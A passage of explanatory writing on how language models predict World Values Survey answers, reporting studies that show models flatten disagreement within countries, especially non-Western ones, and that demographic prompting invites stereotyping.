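A model can predict the most common answer in a country and still misrepresent the people there. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer 1 on a four-point scale and 40 answer 4. A model that predicts 1 for everyone is right 60% of the time, but its predictions show none of the disagreement.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measures this by dividing the standard deviation of a model's predictions by that of the real answers. The prompts described real WVS respondents in about 60 words, covering their age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and broad cultural outlook. The models trained on 15 questions and then predicted the answers to six new ones in the same 12 countries. These are some of the results for the most accurate model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters fine-tuned on the survey with DPO:

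| Country | Answers predicted correctly | Share of the real spread that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 53.5% | 87% |
| United States | 53.1% | 73% |
| China | 53.9% | 60% |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 28% |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 25% |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 11% |

The model predicted the same answers for almost all the Nigerians, yet it was more accurate for them than for Britons, so accuracy alone doesn't show how well it serves a group. Some loss of spread in the answers is unavoidable, because people with the same description can disagree. Ziaei estimates that the best possible single guess for each person would keep about 31% of the spread on average, but the model's predictions for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept less than that.

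The gap between countries is slightly exaggerated because British interviewers did not ask whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. Where this question was asked, the model predicted "never" for everybody, so no spread remained. Counting it as zero for Britain too would lower the British figure to about 72%, still far above Nigeria's.

Before any instruction tuning, the Llama model had no gap between the five Western countries and the other seven. The gap appeared with the first stage of instruction tuning, SFT, which left 81% of the real spread in the Western countries and 43% in the others. Fine-tuning on the survey then widened the gap. However, a smaller Qwen model showed little gap at any stage, so the problem depends on the base model as well as the training.

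Ziaei also used the Qwen model to compare training methods. SFT raised its accuracy on new questions from 38.4% to 52.9%, and DPO to 53.0%. SFT kept slightly more of the spread (68% against 62%), while DPO's predicted distributions were closer to the real ones overall. Both methods only matched the 52.6% accuracy of always choosing the most common answer to each question, although doing that requires knowing the survey results. Reinforcement learning with a reward for exact answers barely changed the model. A reward for choosing answers that were common in the person's country raised accuracy to 47.5% but left only 21% of the spread, since always choosing the most common answer earns the most reward.

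Models may also reflect a culture less well the more it differs from American culture. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compares what local people consider important in their culture with what models emphasise. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched local views less well in countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's match was fairly stable.

### Can a few statements predict one person?

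One response to stereotyping is to predict individuals instead of groups. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turned the WVS answers of 93,000 people into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model reads between 50 and 200 of a person's statements and predicts which others the same person would choose. These are the results for 800 held-out people, on statements that mostly express one side or the other of an issue:

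| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, with a demographic description | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, with 50 statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, with 200 statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar people in the survey | 73.7% |
| Small Llama model trained on other people's answers, with 200 statements | 74.7% |

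GPT-4o is now an old model, but its results illustrate the risk of stereotyping. When given a demographic description of a person, it did worse than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. Adding demographic details to a person's own statements made no significant difference.

The trained eight-billion-parameter Llama model beat the worldwide answer by almost ten points, so people's statements do help predict their other values. Looking up similar people gives most of the same gain, as is also true for some personalised reward models. The model was tested on new people, but it had trained on other people's answers to all the same questions. Fifty statements is also more than most users would provide, and the study didn't test fewer.

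Jiang and colleagues also trained a separate model on data from each of six continents and tested every model on all six. A model usually did best or second best on people from its own continent, but the North American model did best on South Americans and the European model did best on Africans. The Oceania model did poorly almost everywhere else, probably because all its data came from New Zealand, where answers varied less. A model trained on the whole world did at least as well as the local model on every continent. Varied training data seem to help with unfamiliar people, as they do with unfamiliar rules in the card game.

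### Answering a survey and acting on values

Group averages can still help a pollster plan a survey, or give an assistant a first guess to revise once it knows more about the user. But an assistant that assumes every user holds the majority view will misjudge everyone in the minority, however accurate the average is.

Predicting survey answers is also different from acting on the values behind them. A model could predict perfectly how Kenyans rate the importance of family and still give a Kenyan the same advice about caring for a parent that it gives everyone else. Reward models have a similar problem, as the test on titles of research papers showed. A model's survey answers can also be unstable. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) cites evidence that irrelevant changes to the style of a prompt shift a model's stated opinions as much as naming a different culture does.

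Some researchers test free-form writing instead. On OvertonBench, the examples inferred by Mahbub and colleagues raised the score for representing Republican views from 2.80 to 3.88 out of 5, as judged by another language model. *PLURAL* (2026) has people in India, Brazil and Japan compare two responses and pick the one more typical of their country's values. Its researchers also planned to include Malaysia and Zimbabwe but couldn't recruit enough people there, so the groups that most need such a test may be the hardest to include. Both tests are closer to real use than multiple-choice questions, but they measure how well a model expresses a group's views, not what it does when those views conflict with a user's request.

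A system also should not always act on the values it predicts. Kenyans' average answer to the survey question about wife-beating was 3.4, on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always"). A model that answers 1 for every Kenyan is a poor substitute for the survey, but an assistant that became more tolerant of domestic violence whenever its user was Kenyan would be far worse, and would wrong the many Kenyans who answered 1.
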